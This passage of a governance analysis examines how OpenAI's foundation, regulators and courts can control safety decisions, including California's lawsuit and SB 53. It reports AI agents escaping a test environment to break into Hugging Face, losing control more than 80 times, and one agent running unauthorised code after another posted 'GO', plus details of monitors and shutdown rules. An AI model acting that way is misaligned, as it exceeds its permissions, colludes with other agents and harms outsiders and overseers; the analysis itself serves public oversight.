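Since the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can step in if it neglects its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could act if the Foundation's directors fail to remove company directors who undermine the mission, or if the SSC lets the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Their power over charities covers the SSC directly because it is part of the Foundation, and would reach it only indirectly if it were a committee of the company.

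The memorandum adds some specific rights for California:

- **Court.** The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes about the agreement.
- **Notice.** The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- **Experts.** The Attorney General can hire experts to review material transactions on that list and charge reasonable costs to the Foundation.
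- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- **Duration.** The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it alone.

Delaware's Department of Justice secured similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Neither official can veto a release. California's notice period gives the Attorney General three weeks to persuade the Foundation or ask a judge to intervene, but even a change of control does not require his consent. The Foundation has to pay for experts to study a merger, but not to test a model. The memorandum also gives him no right to see test results before a launch. If the chemistry model's testers found the flaw on Monday, he might not hear of it until the next quarterly meeting, long after Friday's release.

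The memorandum sets no penalties. Its only parties are the Attorney General and the Foundation, yet it contains many promises about what the company will do, including publishing an annual report. If the company broke one of these promises, the Attorney General's simplest claim would be against the Foundation, which would then have to make its subsidiary comply.

Paragraph 8 has a similar limit. Read literally, it promises only that the charter contains the mission-only clause. If directors ignored the clause, California might have to argue that the Foundation had neglected its duty to enforce the charter. However, the Attorney General reserved all his other rights and has since used some of them.

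### The record after one year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI on 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Grade | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Control through the special shares; the SSC's power to delay releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contract; meetings with officials; training for shared directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
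| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only clause; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second parent-only director; the annual public report |

The campaign criticizes OpenAI, so its finding of no clear breach carries some weight. But it could confirm only five commitments. It presumed OpenAI had kept eight others, mostly on matters outsiders cannot see, such as whether the approval contract is still in force.

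The doubt about the mission-only clause is open to question. The campaign accepts that the clause is in the charter, but doubts that the company puts safety first, citing the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Those incidents are better evidence of poor monitoring than of directors weighing profits. The campaign's doubt about independent directors also depends on how "independent" is defined, which the memorandum leaves largely to the company's board.

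*OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company a year after the agreements, is harsher. It accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second parent-only director, but calls this the bare minimum. It also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from the nonprofit's mission statement, while Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged since the restructuring. The two are probably describing different texts. The memorandum fixes the mission in the certificate of incorporation, but the word "safely" seems to have been dropped from the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings. Changing that statement matters, but it does not breach the memorandum.

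The *Report Card* overstates the agreement when it says the Foundation must properly staff the SSC. Paragraph 13 requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation has never asked for staff to help the SSC, the company may not have broken any promise, and the Foundation would be at fault.

The annual report should settle some of these arguments. An ordinary Delaware PBC must report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. OpenAI promised "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress toward the mission. Critics expected the first by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but none seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could argue that the memorandum names no date and that "annually" means once in each reporting year. That reading is possible, but the delay would still be a poor start for the one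 commitment designed to let the public check the others.

Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to cover how the SSC has used its powers and how OpenAI would honour its promise to stop competing. The memorandum requires neither, so OpenAI could comply with a much vaguer report.

### California sues the Foundation and the company

Attorney General Rob Bonta said in October 2025 that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In September 2026 his office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of that month it served OpenAI with a subpoena (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November, just over a year after his statement about the concessions.

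The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI will keep working with the office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

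Bonta bases his main claims on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against a danger to the community at large. Both apply to businesses that have never signed anything with him, so these claims do not depend on the memorandum. They also let him sue the company directly and ask for remedies that the memorandum does not mention. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation and order a business to change its practices. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta wants both.

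The case also shows how an unenforceable policy can acquire legal force. Nobody can sue OpenAI merely for breaking an internal safety rule, but a regulator can treat a company's advertising as deceptive if it describes a safety practice the company does not follow. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, and that it failed to follow its own policies. The Florida Attorney General's office made a comparable claim in June, when it sued OpenAI and Altman for allegedly assuring users falsely that ChatGPT was safe. A company can reduce this risk by following the safety practices it advertises, but also by advertising fewer of them.

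The memorandum's information rights seem to have done little for the state. OpenAI had agreed to give the office timely information about its operations before their quarterly meetings. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, the state still needed the power to compel documents despite the meetings, and had not yet obtained them by using it.

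If Bonta wins, an injunction could control how OpenAI tests models internally, which a veto over releases does not cover. But he filed four months after the break-in, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A court can make future tests safer, but it would struggle to stop a particular launch unless someone warned the state in advance.

### How SB 53 turns a framework into a legal duty

California's SB 53 requires companies that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, not the Foundation or a private citizen.

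The law requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the content. It lists subjects that a framework must cover but does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises less.

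Critics say OpenAI has responded to this incentive. On 28 May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect. Not For Private Gain compares the two documents and calls the new one a "watered-down version".

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the campaign |
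|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | Work with them on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging dangers and safeguards | No such assignment |
| Models that only staff use | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The comparison supports the claim that OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are weaker than its voluntary ones, but it does not prove that OpenAI has abandoned the voluntary ones. A company's lawyers would normally put only what the law requires into a compliance document, and OpenAI did pause some training and testing in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical level. The restructuring agreements also let the SSC demand more than either framework requires.

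The last row is the most serious, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The new framework was written to satisfy that law, but could fail to comply if it doesn't adequately cover these risks.

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered the campaign's comparison. It promised on 18 August to update the Preparedness Framework with safeguards for models at the Critical level, but the campaign found no updated version when it published its review the following month. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom after the Hugging Face break-in to support shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53. Such rules would also bind its competitors, which makes them easier for OpenAI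 to accept than a stricter promise of its own.

The law's penalties are small for a company of this size. Suppose a required test would delay a launch and cost $50 million. If skipping it counts as one violation and the state has an even chance of proving it, the expected penalty is at most $500,000, or 1% of what the company saves. The law can still matter if one decision counts as many violations, or through bad publicity. In February 2026, for example, a watchdog group publicly claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Only the Attorney General could take the claim to court.

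### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Private people can rarely enforce a charity's mission. American law leaves this mainly to attorneys general, partly because a charity could otherwise be sued by any of its beneficiaries, who may number in the millions. Donors sometimes have a case if they can show they gave money on particular terms.

Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, tried to bring such a case in federal court in 2024. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) lists breach of charitable trust as its eighteenth claim, alongside accusations of racketeering, false advertising and antitrust violations. Musk controlled a rival AI company, so he stood to gain if OpenAI had to change course. That made it harder to present him as a guardian of the public's interest, though it does not make his claim about the charity wrong.

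The lawsuit did not stop or undo the restructuring. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's plans while the case continued, and the new structure took effect that October, about six months before the trial. It was still in place after the trial, and in June 2026 OpenAI took a first formal step toward selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). One of the world's richest people could pay for years of litigation but could not get a court to act before the deal closed, so an ordinary donor would have much less chance.

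But the case produced information that no regulator had made public. Kolter testified about the SSC's delays, and documents from the case revealed directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. The Economic Security Project reported that a coalition of California groups used this evidence to press Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Private lawsuits may help safety more by exposing facts to officials who can act on them than by winning judgments.

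### What a share listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Listing on a national exchange would lower the shareholding needed to sue over the balancing duty from about $17 billion to $2 million. A small pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could then qualify, but would still face the other obstacles to suing on the company's behalf.

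Most new stockholders would care about their returns, and some of their lawsuits could push the company toward less caution. The mission-only clause would not clearly protect a decision to spend less on a profitable product or to support a law that slows the whole industry. Stockholders would have reason to argue for a narrow reading of "safety and security".

Federal securities law would also give investors a claim if the company misled them about safety and the share price fell when the truth came out. That would make executives more careful about what they tell the market. But any damages would go to investors, not to the people harmed by an unsafe model, and executives could protect themselves by describing the risks at length without reducing any of them.

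A listing could also test the Foundation's powers, because it might involve changes to the share structure that need the Foundation's written approval. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any approval it gives. The attorneys general would have more bargaining power before a listing than after, because OpenAI will want to settle disputes that might frighten buyers. A judge would also be much more reluctant to reverse the new terms once thousands of investors had bought shares under them.

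## The case for each place authority could sit

Lawsuits and penalties mostly come after someone has made a bad decision. A safer design gives the decision to whoever is most likely to make it well, and there are four main options:

- The parent decides. The company needs consent from the parent's board, or one of its committees, before it takes certain actions.
- The operating company decides. Its managers and board have the last word, and the parent can only choose directors and ask questions.
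- The two divide decisions by kind. A written list gives each kind of decision to one of them.
- An outside body decides. A regulator, or another institution that neither of them controls, has the last word.

At Anthropic, the company decides whether to release a model, and its trust elects directors but has no vote on releases. For new medicines, outside regulators decide whether a drug maker may sell them. OpenAI divides safety decisions between its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release, and managers, who make most of the others. Requiring both bodies to consent to the same decision is a different arrangement, and it helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

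### The parent and commercial pressure

The main argument for the parent is that it is freer than the company to turn down money:

1. An unsafe model can do far more harm to the public than to the company's owners.
2. People who are responsible for the company's revenue will therefore tend to accept too much risk.
3. The parent's directors are under less commercial pressure than the company's managers.

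When Anthropic explained its trust in 2023, it compared the dangers of AI to factory pollution and to the risks that banks create for the whole financial system. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public cannot bargain with a company over the risks it imposes on them.

An unsafe model hurts the company too, so its managers have a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. OpenAI, for example, lost weeks of research to the Hugging Face break-in and was sued by California over it. But owners cannot lose more than their shares are worth, and OpenAI's were worth $852 billion in March 2026. If a release has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most about $8.5 billion. A board that looked only at the share price would therefore ignore more than 90% of the expected harm.

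It is harder to show that managers actually accept too much risk. OpenAI's managers put safety ahead of speed at least twice in 2026. They paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models they meant to release, and later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work around the pause as very costly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, and its own framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level.

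OpenAI's pause shows that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. But it followed a break-in that the whole industry knew about, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. Managers probably feel the pressure most when a risk is uncertain and nobody outside the company knows about it.

The parent's freedom from pressure is also open to doubt. Not For Private Gain put the OpenAI Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a six-week delay lowered the share price by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the $1 billion minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. A pension fund that owned OpenAI alongside hundreds of other companies would barely be affected. The Foundation owns almost nothing else, so it is more exposed to a fall in the share price than many of the investors it is supposed to resist.

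However, the Foundation's directors cannot keep the money for themselves, and its mission covers the people an unsafe model would hurt. A charity with that mission could reasonably give up $2 billion if the delay prevents a disaster. The risk is that directors persuade themselves the money would do more good than the delay. The money could fund a lot of medical research, which is easier to picture than a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

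The Foundation could reduce this conflict without losing control, because its control comes from its Class N stock. After a listing, it could sell ordinary shares and buy other investments. If it sold three quarters of its stake, a 1% fall would cost it $500 million instead of $2 billion. But it would give up much of the gain if OpenAI kept growing, and a large sale by the controlling owner might alarm other investors.

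### Voting without owning

Anthropic gave its trustees, whom it calls "financially disinterested", no stake in the company. It wanted them to be independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders, but did not expect them to intervene in everyday decisions. The trustees therefore have a better incentive than OpenAI's Foundation, which has a fortune at stake, but unlike the Foundation they cannot stop a release. Paul Christiano was one of the trust's first five trustees in 2023 and is now a member of OpenAI's SSC.

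Bosch, the German engineering group, separates voting control from financial interest. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94% of the company's capital and receives dividends, but it has no votes. A separate body, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. Those voters don't have to worry that a cautious decision will shrink their own charity's budget, and the charity cannot press the company for higher profits.

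Even with this design, Bosch supplied engine software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests, and in 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. The voting body's recent leaders came from Bosch's management and also chaired its supervisory board. They may have shared the managers' view of the business even though they had little to gain from its profits. One scandal in a company of that size is weak evidence against the design, but it suggests that removing the financial interest is not enough to ensure good supervision.

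The OpenAI Foundation could copy Bosch by keeping its ordinary shares and giving its Class N stock to a new body with different directors. The Foundation's board would have to agree. The transfer would presumably count as a change of control, so California's Attorney General would get 21 days' notice. The new body would also need a secure income, because it would not be very independent if it had to ask the company for its budget every year.

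### The company's knowledge and speed

The argument for the operating company is more practical:

1. The people who build and test a model know more about it than anyone else.
2. Some dangers require a decision within minutes.
3. The company will use its knowledge and speed to prevent harm.

OpenAI's rule for severe alerts is the best evidence that speed matters. Automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that then stops the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up a concern, so the whole process should take about an hour.

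No board could apply this rule itself. The SSC's five members have other jobs, and it could take a day to get them on a call. Even 30 minutes may be too long. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face break-in, one agent held back from running unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

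People who can respond quickly don't always do so. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports an alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. In June, responders who did not see the danger let a test continue. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff should pause if they cannot rule out a danger, which addresses part of the problem.

The parent could set a rule like this even though it could not apply it itself. It could fix the 30-minute limit, ask for a monthly count of how often staff met it, and require the company to get the parent's consent before relaxing the limit. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let the company stop things, but it does little to justify letting the company decide alone when to continue.

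The company's superior knowledge also has limits. OpenAI learned of its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face announced it. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on the tests involved. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A parent would probably have known even less, so the episode is not a reason to move the decision there. But it shows that a company's knowledge depends partly on what it is willing to pay for. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that decides alone can save money by monitoring less, and it also chooses how many people look for risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the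 team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the company will use its advantages for safety. As a remedy, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), who studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that corporate law should require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. This would keep the decision near the people with the knowledge, and managers could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. It would also cover developers that have no parent foundation.

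The committee's members would still come from the company's board, and Fan and Nguyen themselves note that venture capital investors often control startup boards. A legislature can require a committee much more easily than it can make the committee refuse anything. Corporate law also varies by state, so unless the requirement were federal, a company could reincorporate in a state without it, much as Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

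### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

A subsidiary can be more cautious than its parent, although people debating OpenAI assume that the parent is the more cautious of the two. DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted stronger safeguards than its commercial parent did. Its founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never said publicly who sat on it.

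DeepMind's founders then spent years trying to win more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like those some nonprofits use, because they believed a single company should not control very powerful AI. The talks ended that spring without an agreement. A council of senior Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of its shares and paid for nearly all of its research, and in 2019 the parent group waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have left behind the computers and most of their life's work. OpenAI's staff had much more bargaining power in 2023, because a rich competitor offered to hire all of them.

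An earlier experiment at DeepMind ended similarly. In 2016 its health division appointed a panel of outside reviewers who could publish their findings. The panel ended when Google took over the division's main product in 2018. A company or its parent can usually close an outside review it created, so OpenAI's new embedded assessors would be much more secure if a law or a regulator required them.

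DeepMind's case counts against a general rule that the parent should decide. If Google's executives had held a veto over releases, the veto would have belonged to the body with more to gain from selling AI. The argument about commercial pressure supports giving authority to whichever body has the mission and the weaker financial interest. However, nobody knows whether an independent DeepMind would have stayed cautious. It would have had to pay for its own computers, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm largely to do that.

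### Dividing decisions by kind

A division of authority tries to use the strengths of both bodies:

1. Safety decisions differ in how quickly someone must make them and in how badly the company wants a particular outcome.
2. Neither the parent nor the company is the better judge of all of them.
3. The two can agree in advance who makes each one.

OpenAI already divides authority over safety decisions, but mostly by stage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff recommend, managers decide and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees, so each can reasonably believe that another has taken responsibility.

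A clearer division would let many people stop an activity but only the parent's committee restart it. A mistaken restart may let a dangerous model do something nobody can undo, whereas the company can recover the time and computing power lost to a mistaken stop.

The cost of such a rule seems manageable. Suppose staff pause 20 training jobs a month and can fully explain 18 of the pauses within a day. The SSC spends three days on each of the other two, and each day of delay costs $1 million, so its reviews cost $72 million a year. If one in 50 of these unexplained cases would otherwise cause a serious incident, the committee faces about one such case every two years. If it always catches the danger, the reviews are worth their cost when an incident does more than $150 million of harm. If it catches only half of these cases, the threshold is $300 million. These numbers are invented, but the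 company could replace them with figures from its own records after a few months.

Critics of this approach can say that real decisions do not fall into separate categories. OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July was arguably an incident response, an internal use of a model and a restart at the same time. The best solution is to define the parent's power by an event that everyone can see. For example, if someone stops a job for a safety reason, it may not run again without the SSC's consent, however managers classify the decision.

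Some might prefer to give all safety authority to one body, because divided responsibility is easy to evade. That criticism is fair when both bodies vaguely "oversee" safety, but less persuasive when a list assigns each decision to one body and sends anything unlisted to the parent. The parent would get some trivial questions, but it could quickly hand those back.

A list also becomes outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it for some users with more monitoring. A list written a year earlier might not have mentioned such a model. The parent therefore needs a way to add new kinds of decisions without the subsidiary's agreement, because a right to block changes would leave the list's gaps in place. To stop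 the parent from taking over everything, each addition could expire after 90 days unless the subsidiary accepted it.

### An outside body

The last argument starts from a weakness that the parent and the company share:

1. Both gain when the company grows, so neither is free of the conflict.
2. A rule for every developer reduces the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one.
3. An outside body can learn enough to decide well, and can enforce its decision.

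The US government began taking on this role in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

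These events show that an outside body can enforce a decision about a release. The government removed two models from use, which no parent foundation is known to have done. It is much harder to tell whether the government decided well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not explain how the system works, so developers and the public cannot judge the standard it applies. Access before release also does not cover models that only a company's staff use.

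Governments have interests of their own. Security agencies may want a model's hacking abilities for themselves, and officials may favour one developer over another. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the Trump administration a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion, and the government would then have a conflict of interest much like the Foundation's. An independent agency with published criteria, whose decisions could be appealed in court, would reduce these risks. It should own no shares in the companies it supervises.

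National rules also apply only within one country, and Christiano believes that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level would require both domestic and international coordination. OpenAI has publicly supported much of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports public institutions that test models before release. OpenAI also says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A company gives up little by supporting such rules until one of them delays its own product. Still, even a purely American rule would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are one another's closest competitors.

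The greatest difficulty for an outside body is getting the information it needs. The Federal Aviation Administration had legal power over every aircraft, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX and depended on the company to tell it what was new. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about the flight control system involved in both crashes.

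Christiano's standard judges developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, so outsiders would need less knowledge to apply it. It would not give outsiders the power to decide, and he thinks developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down and sharing evidence about risk. An outside body could check whether a company had kept its promises without approving each release.

Outsiders can currently verify very little without the company's help. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest of the six happened about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI has since promised to report straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. The promise is voluntary because the industry has no common disclosure rules. If managers overrule an employee who wants to disclose an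 incident, she can appeal to senior leadership. An appeal to the SSC or a regulator would be more useful to her because the people responsible for the company's reputation would not decide it.

### Four decisions compared

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use, public release and incident response separately, and the case for giving each body authority also differs among them. The table compares the bodies on four decisions. Knowledge means what the body knows when it decides, incentive means how little it gains from taking a risk, speed means whether it can act in time, and accountability means whether anyone can hold it responsible for a mistake.

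| Decision | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed | Accountability | Best placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Company | Outside body | Tie | Tie between parent and outside body | Tie between parent and outside body |
| Internal use | Company | Outside body | Company | Parent | Divided |
| Restart of a halted training run | Company, by a smaller margin | Outside body, then parent | Tie | Parent | Parent |
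| Response to an incident | Company | Tie on stopping it; outside body on disclosing it | Company | Outside body | Divided |

A public release can usually wait a few weeks, so the company's speed matters little, and its testers have time to explain the results to someone else. An outside body has the better incentive because it owns no part of the company. But the American framework is voluntary and secret, whereas the Foundation's SSC has a contract, a duty to the mission and a chairman who has testified in court about its delays. The cases for the parent and an outside body are therefore about equal. A regulator with published criteria would make the outside case stronger. The parent's case would be stronger if the Foundation sold most of its shares and gave the SSC its own staff.

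Internal use involves too many small decisions for a parent or regulator to approve each one. Staff also discover problems while they work, as they did with the model for long tasks. The parent can sensibly approve the limits, such as which models may reach the internet and who may use them, and leave the company to work within them. An outside body might have purer motives, but access 30 days before a release comes too late to affect the months of internal use that precede it.

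The parent's case for authority is strongest when the decision is whether to restart a halted run. Once staff have halted a run, the emergency is over and investigators can write down what they know, so the company loses most of its advantage in speed and some of its advantage in knowledge. The company's incentives are also at their worst, because expensive computers are idle and the managers who want to continue may have approved the original run. OpenAI said on 26 August 2026 that its largest run was still on hold, and restarted it two days later. A month after that, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any such run continues. OpenAI may have had good evidence in August, but an independent committee could have asked to see it in that form before the restart.

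A regulator could also approve restarts, and would have less to gain from them than the Foundation. It would need security clearances, technical staff and continuous access to the company's research, and the current American framework is not known to provide any of these. The Foundation has an advantage here partly because so little outside authority exists today.

During an incident, the company should have the power to stop the model, since nobody else can do it within an hour. It also has a reasonably good incentive to do so, because a model that attacks outsiders may damage the company's own systems too, as OpenAI's models did. Once the model has stopped, the company may want time to prepare its account, while victims need to change their passwords and other developers need to look for the same flaw. A legal deadline for telling an outside body would serve the victims and other developers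 better than a promise that the company can revise. The parent would add little to the disclosure, but it should learn of the incident at the same time, because it may soon have to decide whether the tests can resume.
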